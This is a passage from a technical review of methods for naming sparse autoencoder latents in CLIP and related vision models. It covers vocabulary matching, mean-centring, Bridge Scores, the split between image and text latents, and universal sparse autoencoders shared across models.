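Every latent has a closest word, even when the match is poor, so Zaigrajew and colleagues added three tests. The cosine similarity must exceed 0.42, and the best match must be at least twice as strong as the second best. Each latent also keeps only one word, because the vocabulary contains variants such as "bird" and "birdie". For the reverse-weighted autoencoder, 1,136 matches passed the similarity threshold, 237 remained after limiting each latent to one word, and 140 (2.3 per cent of the latents) also passed the ratio test. Dictionaries two and four times as large produced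 132 and 121 names, so adding latents did not add named concepts.

Latent 3552, named "smile" with a similarity of 0.59, responds most strongly to smiling faces and to captions that mention smiles. Latent 3091 passed the threshold as "alcoholic" at 0.52, although nearly all its top captions are about beer. A latent whose best word was "6" fell below the threshold at 0.40, and its top examples often had nothing to do with the number six. Another latent, from a larger dictionary, matched the fragments "hl", "hri" and "hig" almost equally well. It seems to respond to the letter h, so the ratio test correctly rejected "hl" as its name.

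The type of autoencoder affects the number of names considerably, as these results for dictionaries of 6,144 latents show.

| Autoencoder | Variance unexplained on ImageNet | Latents named after all tests |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, medium penalty | 0.4% | 29 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 17.2% | 238 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 1.1% | 134 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 125 |
| Matryoshka, reverse weights | 0.7% | 140 |

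TopK with 64 active latents produces the most names but loses much of the information in the embedding. With 256 active latents, it comes close to the Matryoshka versions on both measures, so the nested design gives only slightly more names on images. The difference is larger on captions, which none of these autoencoders saw in training. The TopK version leaves 37 per cent of the variance in captions unexplained, compared with 6 per cent for the reverse-weighted Matryoshka version.

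None of the tests measures how many smiling faces the "smile" latent misses. The team checked some names by changing latents and observing the effect. They trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict gender in photographs of celebrities, then raised single latents in an example image. Raising "bearded" moved the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" moved it towards female. Raising "germany" in the embedding of an Irish police car changed its second-closest match in ImageNet to a German police car. These examples suggest that the latents represent roughly what their names imply, but the team chose the examples by hand.

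### The offset between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image and text embeddings share a space but form two separate cones within it. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) measured this on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Pairs of images mostly had positive cosine similarities, as did pairs of captions, but similarities between images and captions were closer to zero.

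A little algebra shows how this can distort names. Write an image embedding as $x = \mu_I + u$ and a word embedding as $t = \mu_T + v$, where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ are the average image and the average word. Then

$$x \cdot t = \mu_I\cdot\mu_T + u\cdot\mu_T + \mu_I\cdot v + u\cdot v .$$

For a given image, the first two terms are the same for every word, so they don't affect which word scores highest. The third term depends only on the word, so it raises some words' scores relative to others by the same amount for every image. Only the last term compares what is distinctive about the image with what is distinctive about the word. Subtracting the two means before taking the dot product leaves only this term. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the means and then rescale the vectors to length one.

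Subtracting the same vector from all the word embeddings changes their dot products with a decoder direction $d_k$ by the same amount. This affects the level of the similarities more than the order of the words, but the level matters when a method uses a fixed cutoff. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract a separate mean for images and for text. They found that also subtracting the autoencoder's bias $b$ from the word embeddings reduced the similarity of even good matches to about 0.2, though over 95 per cent of words kept the same best latent whether or not the bias was subtracted. They therefore don't subtract it, and the cutoff of 0.42 makes sense only for similarities calculated this way.

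### A wrong name from a missing word

Suppose a latent responds to umbrellas, and the vocabulary does not contain the word "umbrella". These are invented cosine similarities between its decoder direction and four words:

| Word | In the vocabulary? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | no | 0.61 |
| rain | yes | 0.46 |
| handle | yes | 0.22 |
| street | yes | 0.18 |

The method names the latent "rain", and the match passes both the threshold of 0.42 and the ratio test (0.46/0.22 = 2.09). A search for rain will then return this latent, even though it responds to umbrellas on a sunny beach and not to a storm at sea. Anyone looking for umbrellas will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for them.

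Adding "umbrella" to the vocabulary corrects the name, but the ratio between the best and second-best words is now 0.61/0.46, or 1.33, so the right name fails the ratio test. Applied strictly, this test would discard most latents whose concept has a synonym or close associate in the vocabulary. The published counts may come from a slightly different test. Zaigrajew and colleagues define the ratio between words, but for the word "6" they report the similarities of its two best latents, 0.40 and 0.17. Their vocabulary also includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu", yet 1,429 matches passed the ratio test on its own, which would be surprising if synonyms made matches fail.

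Rao and colleagues produced real errors of this sort by removing words from the list of names. Two latents, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, had names meaning "bridge". Without that word, the method named them "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous bridge of the right type. When the team added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the method gave each latent the more specific name.

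They also asked people whether the images that most activated a latent had something in common, and whether the latent's name described what they shared. Latents with high cosine similarity to their word did better than those with low similarity, and latents overall did better than CLIP's own neurons. Some latents had a clear theme but a poor name, as one would expect if the right word was missing.

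### Comparing activations with CLIP's judgements

A decoder direction can only be compared with words if it lies in the same space as the text embeddings. Neurons in an ordinary image classifier do not meet this condition. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name such units from their behaviour on a collection of unlabelled images. They first use CLIP to compute the similarity of every image $i$ to every word $j$, which gives a matrix

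$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j .$$

They then record how strongly the unit responds to each image, averaging over positions where necessary, and label the unit with the word whose column in $P$ best fits these responses. For example, a unit that responds to the images CLIP scores as close to "bus", and to few others, is labelled "bus".

Cosine similarity between the two lists works poorly here, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images on which the unit is inactive. The best of the four measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried scores word $t$ for unit $k$ as

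$$\log \prod_{x}\Big[1 + p(x \in B_k)\big(p(t\mid x) - 1\big)\Big] - \lambda \log p(t) .$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that strongly activate the unit, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the word given the image, computed from CLIP's similarities. An image that certainly belongs to the set contributes $p(t\mid x)$ to the product, while an image that certainly doesn't belong contributes a factor of 1. The last term penalises words that fit almost any image.

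A classifier's output neurons provide a fair test because their correct names are the class names. The method found the exact name for 58.1 per cent of 267 output neurons in a network trained to recognise places, compared with 43.8 per cent for Network Dissection. Both chose from the same list of concepts, but Network Dissection needed outlines drawn by people. For 500 randomly chosen neurons elsewhere, the method's descriptions matched well in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. Any systematic error in CLIP's similarities would pass into the names. For example, if CLIP places a photograph of the written word "cat" close to "cat", a unit that detects lettering could be named after the animal.

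### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a CLIP model whose own embeddings are sparse, so it needs no autoencoder. They changed the usual recipe by widening the embedding from 768 to 55,296 numbers and applying a ReLU to it. In their sparser version, only 0.47 per cent of the numbers are nonzero for a typical input. Its accuracy on ImageNet without labelled training was 77.0 per cent, compared with 78.0 for an ordinary model trained on the same data, and across six such tests the two models had the same average accuracy.

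Images and text pass through encoders with the same 55,296 outputs, so naming needs no comparison of directions. Qin and colleagues ran a list of words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. In symbols, if $z_k(v)$ is the value of feature $k$ for the word $v$, the name is

$$s_k = \arg\max_{v \in V} z_k(v) .$$

The list has 98,619 words. It combines the first word of each synonym set in WordNet, a large lexical database, with the 20,000 common words that Oikarinen and Weng used. Taking one word per set reduces near-duplicates.

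The features for "dog" and "cat" respond to photographs and logos of the animal as well as written words for it. Other features are harder to name. The top words of one feature are mostly names of British cities, while its top images show British money, buildings and food. Another responds to both dog roses, which are flowers, and their fruit. A word list can indicate the subject of such features without showing exactly what they detect.

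Qin and colleagues also tested whether the names predict the features' effects on a larger model. They connected the sparse encoder to a language model, which they asked to name the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Before the language model received an image, they switched off the features that the correct class name activated most and raised those for a randomly chosen class. The answers shifted from the correct class towards the new one, but strongly raising many features garbled the output. This is much better evidence for the names than a gallery of top images, although it comes from a model trained in this unusual way. The sparse model was also slightly worse at matching images with captions. The team suspects that it concentrates on the main subject of a picture. If so, it might miss an umbrella in the background.

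### Describing the top images

A vision-language model can describe a feature in a phrase, without a fixed list of words. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 131,072 latents on a middle-to-late layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. To name a latent, they averaged its activation over the 576 patches of each of 46,684 images and chose the five images with the highest averages. They blacked out everything except the patches that activated the latent, then prompted a 72-billion-parameter model to describe what the visible parts had in common or to report that it found no common pattern. The model described one latent as "French fries" and another as "railway tracks".

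Two people checked each of 60 descriptions, and the team reports a consistency of 0.75 overall and 0.85 for objects. An automatic segmentation tool also outlined whatever each description named. The overlap (IoU) between these outlines and the active patches averaged 0.19 for objects, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Both checks look at images that strongly activate the latent, so they provide little evidence about images of French fries that don't.

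Blacking out the background removes context that might help with the description. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, kept this masking but gave the describing model the question and answer that accompanied each image in the dataset. They then used CLIP to test whether each latent's description was among the closest of all the descriptions to that latent's images. The average success rate rose from 0.25 with the earlier method to 0.66. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the new method described only 602 latents from their images and the old one 1,391, so each description was probably compared with fewer others. In a coarser test using only broad categories such as "object" or "texture", the new method scored slightly lower than the old one for objects (39.0 against 40.7).

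Latents can sometimes be labelled with existing descriptions instead of new ones. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses autoencoders that other researchers trained on a language model's text activations. With image patches as input, it looks up the active latents in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents and their descriptions. For a patch that shows a dog, it can find the description "dog". This requires image tokens to activate the same latents as text, which they do in the later layers of Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 without further training.

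### Words in place of latents

SpLiCE avoids the problem of naming by starting from the names. It takes 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are frequent in LAION captions, and removes any that are nearly identical to another in CLIP's space. The centred text embeddings of these 15,000 terms form the columns of a fixed dictionary $C$. For each centred image embedding $z$, the method looks for a short list of non-negative weights:

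$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The result is a weighted list of 5 to 20 terms, such as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog" for images of curly-coated retrievers. The weights cannot be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Subtracting the means is therefore essential, because a sum of word embeddings with positive weights stays in the cone of text embeddings and cannot reach the image embeddings. When Bhalla and colleagues skipped this step, classification, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse.

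The method relies on CLIP's embeddings being roughly additive. To check this, the team placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and expressed the embedding of the whole canvas as a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. The weights were close to one half each, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the true embedding was about 0.76, so additivity is a useful approximation but far from exact.

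The word lists preserve much of CLIP's classification accuracy but reconstruct its embeddings poorly, often no better than a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings that doesn't describe the picture's content. The missing part could also include content the vocabulary has no word for. Many ImageNet classes are animals with long names, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably. A learned dictionary could include a direction for this bird even if nobody had supplied its name.

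A word in the list may also describe something other than the object. Images of monarch butterflies often received the term "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch images in ImageNet's validation set contain purple flowers. The term is accurate for those images, but a monarch detector based on it would detect flowers.

### Chest X-rays without a vocabulary

The methods that match latents with words depend on a good vocabulary, which may not exist in a specialised field. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU autoencoder on MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and their reports. A finding in an X-ray may need a phrase that gives its type, severity and side of the body, and they judged a robust list of medical terms too difficult to build. Instead, they asked MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to describe what each latent's most activating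 images had in common.

They then gave MedGemma the description it had written of the latent, along with equal numbers of images that did and did not activate the latent, and asked which images matched. Guessing would be right half the time. The autoencoder yielded 21 distinct descriptions that were about 70 per cent accurate or better, while the raw coordinates of MedCLIP's embeddings yielded two. The most accurate, at 82 per cent, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema".

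These results are weak compared with those for "smile" or "cat". Four of the 21 descriptions concern fluid around the right lung, and many combine several findings, so they do not give a doctor one latent per condition. The same model wrote the descriptions and judged the images, so a consistent mistake, such as confusing two conditions, could go unnoticed. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the names. The team also used labels earlier in the process, choosing among autoencoders by how closely single latents followed 14 diagnostic labels on a set with 200 images per label.

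### The remaining supervision

For ordinary photographs, a latent in CLIP can be named without anyone labelling images for the purpose. People still supply the word list, and the text encoder learned what the words mean from captions that people wrote. These captions provide supervision on a very large scale, which is collected once and can be used for any concept with a name. It can also be used with models that have no text encoder. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled images to learn a linear map from the activations of ordinary image classifiers to CLIP's embeddings. They could then compare the mapped activations with CLIP's embeddings of captions about a concept, after subtracting the means.

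Someone who wants to find cats with CLIP can do so without an autoencoder, by embedding the word "cat" and selecting the images closest to it. Rao and colleagues compared this direct search with named latents on a set of scenes with labelled attributes. The attributes from the latents overlapped with the correct ones by 18.3 per cent, and those from the direct search by 22.0 per cent. The search had an advantage because it started from the right words, whereas the autoencoder had to learn latents that happened to match them. For a known object, then, the latents were no improvement on CLIP's text encoder, but they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to search for.

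The latents are much more useful when a classifier is trained on all of them with labels. Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all the latents of a CLIP ResNet-50 and reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 73.3 per cent of an ordinary linear probe on the embeddings. CLIP reached 59.6 per cent using only the class names. Rao and colleagues also used the latents' names to correct a classifier by hand. In one dataset, every land bird in the training images appears on land and every water bird on water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. They limited the classifier to latents whose names related to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 86.6 per cent for land birds on water, and from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent for water birds on land.

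## Whether images and text share latents in CLIP

CLIP's text encoder can be used to match a latent to the word "cat", but using that latent to find cats in images assumes that it is active for photographs of cats. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on images, so any latent that was active in training was active for some image. Other autoencoders are trained on both images and captions, and may learn separate latents for cats in photographs and cats in captions.

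### Latents for images and latents for captions

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for shared latents in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an autoregressive model (one trained to predict its input piece by piece). For each model they took 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO and trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on them. They then gave each latent $k$ a *modality score*, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

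$$M_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k]} .$$

A latent scores 1 if it is active only for images and 0 if it is active only for text. In all four models, the scores cluster at these two extremes, with a smaller group around 0.5. The team describes almost all latents as belonging to one modality, but published histograms without a percentage. Weighting each latent by its *energy* (its average activation) makes the split even sharper. In such a dictionary, a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" would usually activate different latents.

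The team also checked whether retraining would produce the same latents. They trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points, matched the latents between each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched directions. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 latents, but 0.92 for the 512 with the most energy, which account for about 99 per cent of all activation. Changing the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5 changed how many latents of each kind appeared, but the high-energy ones stayed much the same.

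The stable latents represent common things such as "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones include those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Someone looking for a rare object may therefore find a latent for it after one training run and none after the next. A linear probe with a penalty on its weights gives the same direction each time it is trained on the same labelled images, because its loss has a single minimum.

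### Directions that barely separate images from text

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether a latent that is active only for captions has a decoder direction that points away from the images and towards the text. They used each latent's decoder direction as a classifier, taking its dot product with every embedding and measuring how well these values separated images from captions. The directions of the highest-energy latents often separated them almost perfectly. Many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they are nearly at right angles to the difference between images and text.

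Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction with what they call the projection effect. A latent is active only if its score is among the highest, so a slight difference between images and captions can determine whether it is active.

Suppose there are 5,000 images and 5,000 captions, and 50 of each are about cats. A cat latent scores 0.30 on the cat captions, 0.26 on the cat photographs and 0 on everything else, and the threshold for being among the top $k$ is 0.28. The latent is then active for every cat caption and no cat photograph, so its modality score is 0. But a classifier that labels everything above 0.28 as text and everything else as an image gets only the 50 cat captions and the 5,000 images right, an accuracy of 50.5 per cent.

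The example also shows a weakness of the test. Any latent for a rare object will have an accuracy near 50 per cent, because most inputs have nothing to do with the object. This result shows that the latent is not a general marker of text, but not that it responds in the same way to photographs of cats and captions about cats.

### The Bridge Score

Two latents can represent the same object without ever being active for the same kind of input. The *Bridge Score* of Papadimitriou and colleagues identifies such pairs from images with matching captions. For latent $i$ on the image side and latent $j$ on the text side,

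$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\, z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j) .$$

The first factor is large if latent $i$ is active for images whose captions activate latent $j$. The second is the cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions.

In this invented example, latent 1 responds to cats in photographs and latent 2 to cats in captions.

| Image | Caption | $z_1^{\text{img}}$ | $z_2^{\text{txt}}$ | Product |
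|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | "a cat on a sofa" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Kitten in a box | "a kitten in a box" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kitchen, cat in a corner | "a white kitchen" | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | "a red bus" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 1.0. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the full matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The diagonal entries are zero because neither latent is active for both images and text. If a single latent had all these activations, its diagonal entry would be 1.0, since its cosine similarity with itself is 1. The cosine similarity also helps to exclude pairs of latents for things that merely appear together. A text latent for sofas may often be active when latent 1 is, but if their directions are nearly perpendicular, its score will be close to zero.

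The score depends on how common the object is. If the same two cat pairs were among 400 pairs instead of four, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.006. It can therefore rank the possible partners of one latent, but a lower score for yaks than for cats does not mean that the yak match is worse.

In CLIP, the score linked a text latent for "banana" to image latents for bananas on a table, in someone's hand, or cut up. One word can correspond to several image latents, which is feature splitting across modalities. Finding these links requires captioned images but no object labels.

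### How much of the split comes from the autoencoder

The split between image and text latents could come from the embeddings or from how the autoencoder learns. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, argue that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible. If an image and its caption have similar embeddings but no latents in common, one of the image's directions must point partly the same way as one of the caption's. The dictionary can then express the caption with the image's direction plus a new direction for the remainder. This proves that a dictionary with shared latents exists, but the construction can add as many as one entry per image-caption pair, so it gives little evidence about dictionaries of a practical size.

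Their method gives the autoencoder a reason to share. For the latents $z$ of an image and $w$ of its caption, they add a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2} .$$

The sum is 2 if the image and caption activate different latents with strength 1 each, but only 1.41 if they both activate the same latent with that strength. The full version also switches off the same random fifth of the latents for an image and its caption during training.

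On CLIP embeddings of COCO, 5,364 of an ordinary TopK autoencoder's 8,192 latents were active for both images and captions, and the penalty raised this to 6,987. The first figure seems to contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues because it uses a much looser criterion. A latent counts as shared if at least one image and one caption among 10,000 pairs activate it, even if it is otherwise active only for images. On SigLIP 2, the full method raised the number of shared latents from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288. Most of the increase came from latents that had never been active before, while the number active for a single modality fell only from 3,824 to 3,441.

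Kaushik and colleagues also classified ImageNet photographs by comparing each photograph's latents with those of the class names, which works only if images and text share some latents. Accuracy was 30.3 per cent with the ordinary autoencoder and 37.3 per cent with the full method, compared with 68.6 per cent for CLIP's own embeddings. Even with the full method, the dictionary loses much of the agreement between images and words that CLIP learned.

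Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from the assumption that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and text. Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what is left. To this they add a small reward for similarity between the latents of an image and those of its caption. (Some shared dictionaries go further and force the same latents to be active for both.)

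Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether such a reward creates the sharing it is meant to detect, using artificial data whose true directions they knew. When the concepts were not shared, the ordinary and aligned autoencoders recovered them about equally well, with agreement scores of 0.83 and 0.81. When the concepts were shared, the ordinary version scored 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. The reward therefore improved recovery of shared concepts without creating false shared latents, though recovery was far from complete. A weight ten times too high produced latents that were always active, so the reward's strength needs to be set carefully.

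They then trained both versions on a million embeddings from each of six models, including two OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. In the table below, $\rho$ is the total Bridge Score of pairs with at least one shared latent divided by the total for pairs with none. The last two columns show how much worse the rebuilt embeddings became at matching images with captions after the team removed all latents active for only one modality.

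| Model | $\rho$, ordinary | $\rho$, aligned | Recall lost, ordinary (points) | Recall lost, aligned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.33 | 4.23 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared latents connect images and text, contrary to Papadimitriou and colleagues. The table supports this for most of the models, but the paper overstates some results. For example, it says $\rho$ rises more than tenfold across models, which is true only of the base CLIP model. That model also loses 12.5 points of recall without its single-modality latents, so those latents still matter there. The paper also defines "shared" broadly, including any latent with between 5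 and 95 per cent of its energy in images, though the team reports that the exact cutoff makes little difference.

The ordinary autoencoders already have a ratio above 1 in four of the six models. On the base CLIP model, the ratio is 0.46 with a ReLU autoencoder, 0.97 with BatchTopK and 1.98 with TopK. A BatchTopK dictionary eight times as large, with 50 active latents instead of 20, had a ratio of 2.71. The degree of separation that Papadimitriou and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

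The energy weighting may also have exaggerated the split between image and text latents. In the matching-pursuit dictionaries, the highest-energy latents for a single modality are near copies of each other, with average cosine similarities above 0.9, and no two are active at once. Together they act as a constant that marks an embedding as image or text. If BatchTopK dictionaries contain similar latents, much of the energy in their single-modality latents has little to do with objects.

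### Active for both, but for different things

A latent that is active for both images and text may still represent something different in each. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tried to make latents more consistent across the two by cleaning up the image side. They worked on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which, like LLaVA-NeXT, processes image patches and text tokens in one sequence, so their results do not apply directly to CLIP's embeddings.

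They first group the patches of each image into regions, using their closeness and how much attention the model pays from one to another. If $s_{gj}$ is the strength of latent $j$ in region $g$, with $G$ regions and $N$ latents, training adds weighted versions of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_{gj}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_{gj} .$$

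The first discourages a latent from being active in several regions. A latent with strength 1 in each of three regions adds 9 to the sum, while three latents with strength 1 in one region each add 3. The second encourages patches in a region to share latents, because $s_{gj}$ is the square root of the sum of squares over the patches. Four patches that activate the same latent with strength 1 add 2, while four that each activate a different latent with strength 1 add 4.

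At layer 15, the average overlap (IoU) between a latent's active patches and the best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement is expected, since the regions come from the same grouping method that the penalties use. A language model also summarised what activated each latent in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. Among latents with both summaries, the share whose summaries agreed rose at every layer, with the largest rise at layer 5, from 29.4 to 33.7 per cent.

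The method made shared latents more consistent on average, but fewer latents had summaries for both modalities. Multiplying the share of latents with both summaries by the share of those that were consistent gives the share of all interpretable latents that had a consistent meaning in images and text. This rose from 22.7 to 24.3 per cent at layer 5 but fell at the other three layers, including a drop from 21.9 to 14.1 per cent at layer 15.

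A latent can be active for both images and text without encoding the same concept in each. One latent responds to dogs in pictures and to the words "dog" and "puppy", but another responds to pugs in pictures and the word "umpire" in text. Simply counting the latents active in both modalities would include the second one too. Lanza and colleagues therefore describe each latent's images and text separately, then compare the two descriptions using the text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN.

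### Names that lead to the wrong latent

Suppose that in the Bridge Score example, the text latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the embedding of the word "cat", and the image latent's has 0.3. A search for "cat" through the text encoder then returns the text latent, which is inactive for every photograph. Its recall as a cat detector is zero, even though the image latent responds to cats in photographs. Running the text latent on unlabelled images would reveal the problem, and the Bridge Score could then be used to find the matching image latent. A probe trained on image embeddings avoids the problem because its training labels are assigned to the images themselves.

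Image latents can also receive bad names, because their directions may not be close to any word. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP embeddings to detect blonde hair in celebrity photographs, then listed the names of the latents whose directions best matched the probe's weights. With the ordinary autoencoder, the top seven names included "cactus" and "polar bear". With the full version of their method, the names included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which also suggested that the probe relied partly on gender. This is only one example, but both lists used the same probe, so the strange names came from the dictionary and the way its latents were named.

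## One dictionary for several models: Universal Sparse Autoencoders and SPARC

Someone who has found a cat latent in an autoencoder for CLIP has to search again in one for DINOv2. The two models' activation vectors have different coordinates, and each autoencoder numbers its latents arbitrarily, so latent 279 may respond to cats in one and to staircases in the other. Even two autoencoders for the same model can differ, as they did for SigLIP 2. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 latents, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs.

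A shared dictionary would save work because each latent would need to be named only once for all the models. It would help most with DINOv2, which has no text encoder. If DINOv2 and CLIP's text encoder activated the same latent for cats, a researcher could use the word "cat" to find the matching DINOv2 feature directly.

### Matching neurons by correlation

The older approach is to match features after training. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this for neurons in eight vision models, three of which generate images. The other five included a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, CLIP's ResNet and two versions of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The team had a generator produce 1,600 images, ran them through the other models, and enlarged the activation maps to a common size. If $F^j_{i,x}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at position $x$ of image $i$ in one model, and $G^k_{i,x}$ the same for neuron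 $k$ in another, their similarity is the Pearson correlation

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,x}\big(F^j_{i,x}-\bar F^j\big)\big(G^k_{i,x}-\bar G^k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}\big(F^j_{i,x}-\bar F^j\big)^2\;\sum_{i,x}\big(G^k_{i,x}-\bar G^k\big)^2}} .$$

Every neuron has a closest partner in the other model, even if the match is poor, so the team kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest. After they merged near-duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained for each dataset. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish, these included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and outlines and shading.

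The matching uses no labels, so a person has to name each concept from examples. One group of matched neurons could have been mistaken for hat detectors, but the team generated images that strongly activated the neurons and found that they responded to the colour red.

Most neurons in one model have no reliable match in another, and the unmatched share grows with model size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons between vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, including DINOv2 and open versions of CLIP. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give only about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60 per cent. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so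 the matching procedure probably does not create the pattern. The matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features get their own neurons, while each network mixes the rest in its own way. If so, matching single neurons will miss many of the concepts that two models share.

### Encoding with one model and decoding into all

A *universal sparse autoencoder* (USAE) learns the common dictionary during training, so latents don't have to be matched across models afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6,144 latents on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with labels to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same numbering of latents.

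At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random and encodes its activation vectors. It then tries to rebuild the vectors of all $M$ models from the result:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\rVert .$$

$A^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s vectors for a batch of image patches, and $D^{(j)}$ holds its decoder directions. The step updates only the encoder and decoder of model $i$. Suppose DINOv2's decoder already has a direction for cats at latent 5. When SigLIP is model $i$ and the patch shows a cat, SigLIP's encoder can lower the loss by activating latent 5, because DINOv2's decoder will then add the cat direction.

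Patches have to correspond across models for this to work, so the team resampled DINOv2's patches to the same grid as the other models'. They also standardised the activations so that models with larger values would not dominate the loss. When the shared autoencoder encoded and decoded activations for the same model, it preserved 77 per cent of the variance for DINOv2, 61 per cent for SigLIP and 59 per cent for the ViT. Separate autoencoders preserved about 80 per cent for DINOv2 and 70 per cent for the other two, so sharing the dictionary made reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

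### Shared and model-specific concepts

Thasarathan and colleagues first measured whether the models activate a latent equally often. If $q_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the times that latent $k$ fires, the latent's *firing entropy* is

$$H_k = \Big(\sum_i q_i \log\tfrac{1}{q_i}\Big) \Big/ \log M .$$

With three models, a latent that fires equally often in each scores 1, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.63. The actual scores peaked at 1 and about 0.6, so a large group of latents fires in all three models and another group fires mainly in two. More than 1,000 latents were at the upper peak, and few scored below 0.2.

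Entropy only compares a latent's total firings in each model, so a latent that fires for 100 patches of cats in DINOv2, 100 patches of buses in SigLIP and 100 patches of grass in the ViT also scores 1. The team therefore calculated, for each model, the proportion of a latent's firings that occur on patches where it also fires in both other models. Among the 1,000 latents that contribute most to reconstruction, this proportion was 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. For roughly the top 100, it was between 0.5 and 0.8. Most firings of a typical latent are therefore not common to all three models, even though the dictionary was built to be shared.

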